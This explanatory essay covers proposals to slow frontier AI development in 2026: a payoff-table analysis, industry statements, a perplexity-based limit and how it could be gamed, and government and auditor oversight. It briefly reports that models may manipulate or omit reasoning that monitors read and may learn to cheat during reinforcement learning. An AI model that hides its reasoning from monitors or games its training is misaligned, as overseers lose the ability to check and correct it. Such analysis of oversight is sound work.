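Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or continue. In the table, the first number shows how good an outcome is for A, and the second shows how good it is for B.

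| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both continue, so both would rather slow down together. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both continue. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

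An agreement to slow down changes these numbers only if there is a penalty for breaking it. Suppose the penalty is 3 and inspectors catch half of all violations, so a company that continues expects to lose 1.5. If the other company slows down, continuing is now worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. If the other company continues, continuing is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than the 0 from slowing down. Slowing down is now better in both cases. If inspectors caught only one violation in five, the expected penalty would be 0.6, and continuing while the other company slowed down would be worth 3.4, still more than the 3 from keeping the agreement.

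Verification can help even without penalties if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every month for a year, and each will resume as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated. A company that cheats gains 1 for every month its cheating stays secret and loses 2 for every month after that, so it benefits only if it can hide the cheating for more than eight months. This is less reassuring if AI is automating AI research, because a few hidden months might then produce a lead that nobody could close.

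In the table, the companies are equals, but a company with a comfortable lead can wait for a while and stay ahead. If slowing down alone were worth 2 to A instead of 0, A would do better to slow down when B continues. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back training unilaterally in 2026, so executives who say that competition leaves them no choice are exaggerating, at least for delays of a few weeks.

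The numbers also depend on what each company believes about catastrophic risk, so two companies that disagree about it would have different payoffs. A company that expects an uncontrolled model to kill everyone, including its developers, would not value winning the race at 4. The least worried company is the most tempted to continue. The table also leaves out the effects on everyone else. Two companies might each get 3 from an agreement that also kept a smaller competitor out of the market.

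### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

The statement of 28 July 2026 says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and does not call for a slowdown now.

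akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the first day's signatory list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Most of those who gave a job title were researchers or engineers, but recruiters, product managers and sales staff signed too. The total soon rose to 1,224 and later to the 1,324 that Willison reported. Mowshowitz noted that one leading developer, SpaceX's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

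Dario Amodei signed the statement, as did his Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, also signed. Sam Altman is not among the executives at the head of the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Jacob Coxon signed it before he resigned from Anthropic in September.

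The signatories were a small minority of their companies' employees. Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that, by the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Many others may have agreed but not heard about it in time or not wanted to sign. Mowshowitz thought that senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues, which matters because they have more influence over what the companies train.

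Some opponents of the statement said that any groundwork for an international agreement was a step towards tyranny, or that the companies were protecting their profits. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately, and the engineers would not begin by praising its potential to improve commutes. He also doubted that better security and oversight could restrain self-improving machines.

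Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate, so that people who disagree about the size of the risk, or about whether it is time to slow down, could all support building the means to do so. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed on that basis, saying that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. The statement is therefore good evidence that insiders want the option of slowing down, but not of how many would use it. It also contains no requests to the companies themselves, although its signatories included executives who could have promised to publish measurements or admit inspectors without waiting for the government.

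### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

One of those executives, Pachocki (2026), went further six weeks later in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September. He wrote that OpenAI's internal results led him to expect progress to continue until AI systems largely drive their own development. He believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

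Pachocki's argument starts from how little developers understand about generalisation, meaning how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training. They have no satisfactory theory to predict this, so they depend on observing what models do. OpenAI has mainly monitored models' written reasoning, but he gave three reasons why this was becoming less reliable. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, and doing so can teach a model what to leave out. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, newer models can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down.

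Pachocki proposed turning voluntary policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". He suggested that a network of outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them, but did not choose between these options, which would have different powers. Auditors can report a failure but usually cannot stop a training run, whereas a national agency can stop one, though only where its laws apply. An international body could in principle cover both Chinese and American developers if their governments agreed. Until such rules existed, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace, and he said that OpenAI would hold off on further scaling on its own when necessary.

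Yet the same essay says that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki acknowledged the tension and said that greatly accelerating AI research was not necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively. His position is close to the one in the payoff table, except that he expects to hold back alone for a time.

A few days later, Amodei (2026) made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. By then the chief executives of three competing developers had endorsed some form of slowdown but had not agreed on how to measure one.

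### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI proposed a measure in two texts in November. Pachocki alone signed the first, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), dated 22 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared on 30 November, lists Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI as authors.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, its log-perplexity is

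−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

A lower perplexity score means a model predicts text better. OpenAI calculates the score after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that the company tests models on its internal source code because the models have not seen it before.

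GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% (e^−0.99) to 47% (e^−0.76). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability reaches about 50%. He does not know what those abilities will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

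He therefore proposed that developers agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. The agreement would then set a second limit, and so on. In their later text, Altman and Brockman state the same idea as two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

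A limit on perplexity accounts for improvements that a limit on computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in California's law, misses, because researchers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of operations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity "a natural metric to track". By publishing its scores, OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, which is some evidence that the company meant the proposal seriously.

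In terms of the game, OpenAI has suggested something for inspectors to measure but left most of the agreement unwritten. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the second text does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the line. The text leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Several OpenAI employees said online that Pachocki had not been making a specific proposal. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the text's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh on a first proposal, but no company could break the agreement as it stands.

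### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Comparing companies is the easiest problem to fix. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's (Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum in the formula is 80 for both. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.80, while one that divides it into 125 scores 0.64 and appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

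Anthropic answered on 4 December, when Kaplan published the company's own scores. He objected that the two scales cannot be compared because each developer tests on its own private code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

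Kaplan's other, more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, and models gain many of their abilities afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have almost the same score, near 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal index of capability GPT-4o gets 127 and o1 gets 142.5. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in perplexity. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

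A limit on pretraining alone could increase the danger. Kaplan expects developers would respond by scaling up reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path". Insiders feared that models were learning to cheat during that stage. Pachocki had listed his idea's neglect of later training as one of its weaknesses, and his phrase "other measurements" could cover that training.

Companies could also game the limit. Developers normally want low perplexity, but under a limit a company would want its most capable models to have high perplexity. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give any token containing that letter a probability of zero. Because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too, although it could still do almost everything it did before. Auditors would notice that trick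 at once, but they would need access to the training data and methods to notice subtler ones.

A limit on finished models also does not stop research into better ways of training them. A company could store up new methods and use them all when the limit rose, or someone outside the agreement could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that a slowdown followed by some catching up still gives safety researchers more time, and that companies could amend a flawed standard after adopting it.

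Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a way to restrict the research as well. Companies would log what every part of their computing power was doing, and auditors would check the logs. In their example, the share of computing power used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown if companies were determined to cheat, but think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. Under this proposal, developers could still use their computers profitably during a slowdown, so they would lose less by complying. They would also have to show outsiders far more than a single score.

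### What the US government has already done

While the companies discussed future limits, US officials were already deciding who could use new models. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Executive orders direct federal agencies and cannot by themselves force a private company to hand over a model, and this one expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government ended up with a licensing system in practice.

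What happened to Anthropic is the strongest evidence for that view. On 12 June, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls legally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people, and Congress authorised them to protect national security and advance foreign policy. They are an imprecise way to settle a dispute over safeguards. The order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen, as well as Fable 5 from the public. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

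The government reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI initially limited access. A company can legally refuse such a request, but it is hard to treat the request as entirely voluntary when the same government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models.

The most recent intervention concerns how companies make decisions, not individual models. On 29 September several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

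| Intervention in 2026 | Power used | Grounds or purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Direction to federal agencies | Government access before release | Voluntary framework, up to 30 days' access |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export controls | National security and foreign policy, the general purposes of such controls | Both models unavailable until 1 July |
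| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | Request | Security concerns | OpenAI began with restricted access |
| White House Accord, September | Voluntary commitments | Better safety standards and practices | Auditors due by 31 December |

These cases show that a government can stop a release within days, which no employee or outside evaluator has done. They provide much less evidence about whether it chose the right models to stop. All the interventions in June came at or near release, and none covered the internal use of models or the training of new ones, where much of the danger from misalignment arises.

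### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

The six companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work without shared standards. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, which gives an auditor without outside supervision a reason to keep its client happy. Businesses choose and pay their financial auditors too, but after a series of accounting scandals, Congress created a body in 2002 to inspect those firms.

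Kaplan's December post proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, an idea missing from both of OpenAI's November texts. An evaluator who works inside a company can see failed experiments, messages between colleagues and models the company may never release. METR has this kind of access at Anthropic. An outside tester normally sees only the model and documents the developer supplies, for as long as the developer allows.

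OpenAI has used outside assessors for some time. In a post on external testing, it says they make its evaluations more rigorous and guard against "self-confirmation", and it describes the confidentiality and publication terms they accept. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to questions about the company's practices. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

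If OpenAI and METR had disagreed about a sentence, OpenAI could have withheld its approval. METR could then have refused to publish, which the public might have noticed, but it could not have published its own version without breaking the agreement. METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report was subject to a similar veto, which Anthropic did not use. A developer may have good reasons for a veto, since a careless sentence could reveal a security flaw, but the developer is also the party whose conduct is in question.

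Embedding an evaluator in the company does not settle such disputes, and it makes some of them more urgent. If an evaluator finds what it considers a serious problem three days before a launch and can report only to the managers responsible for the launch, those managers decide whether the problem is serious. The evaluator could have more effect if it had the right to go directly to a regulator or to a board committee that can delay the release, such as OpenAI's. Alternatively, the launch could be postponed automatically until someone independent of both sides has ruled on the dispute, but that would make the evaluator powerful enough to need supervision too.

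### Objections to outside control

Moving a release decision outside the company can make it less transparent. A developer that releases a model usually publishes test results and some explanation of why it went ahead. In early November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the details of how a model assists hacking would help hackers. But officials could publish the criteria for restricting a model, the date when a restriction will end and a summary of the reasons without revealing attack methods. Without this information, people who disagreed about whether Fable 5 was too dangerous to release can learn little from the 19 days when nobody could use it.

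Secrecy also makes political misuse harder to detect. An official who can approve customers one at a time can reward a friendly company, punish a critical one or keep a useful model for the government. Nothing in the public record shows that political misuse was the motive in June. Written criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would limit the danger, as they do with other licences. They would also protect cautious companies, because a government with authority over releases could press a reluctant developer to go faster, especially if it believed that China was catching up. The president whose administration withdrew Anthropic's models in June later called appeals for a slowdown a "hoax".

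A third worry is that the largest companies will write rules that suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the AI industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that affects every company equally preserves the leader's position. Complying with rules also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million audit would cost 10% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 million, but 0.01% for one that brings in $50 billion.

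Whether this objection applies depends on the rule. A limit on perplexity would first constrain the company with the best pretrained model, and its competitors could catch up until they reached the same limit. Because leading companies would lose from such a rule, their support for it would be better evidence of sincerity than their support for an expensive approval procedure. A government can also exempt small developers, as California does from its heavier duties. Amodei has asked for legislation as well as an industry agreement. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists principles for such a law and describes steps Anthropic had already taken towards them.

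Karpf's question about who should decide remains even if the rule is fair. A company's leaders can be sincere about the danger and still prefer the limits that hurt their company least. Elected legislators answer to the people who bear the risk, but they depend heavily on the companies for information about it.

That dependence is the main reason to doubt officials' expertise. Thirty days of access is much longer than the week OpenAI gave its own testers for GPT-4o, but it helps only testers who know what to look for. Some government testers do, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which produced some of the most informative public evidence about what Mythos Preview could do. But the institute also gave Mythos 5 the internet access that let the model affect people outside the test, so even capable evaluators can create risks.

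A government can set useful limits on a model without understanding it better than its developer does. It can require the developer to make a case for release, pay independent experts to attack that case, and refuse permission if the experts succeed. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about the model, and officials only have to judge an argument between specialists. The officials still need enough knowledge to recognise a weak answer, and enough independence to reject one from a company that the country's economy or armed forces depend on.
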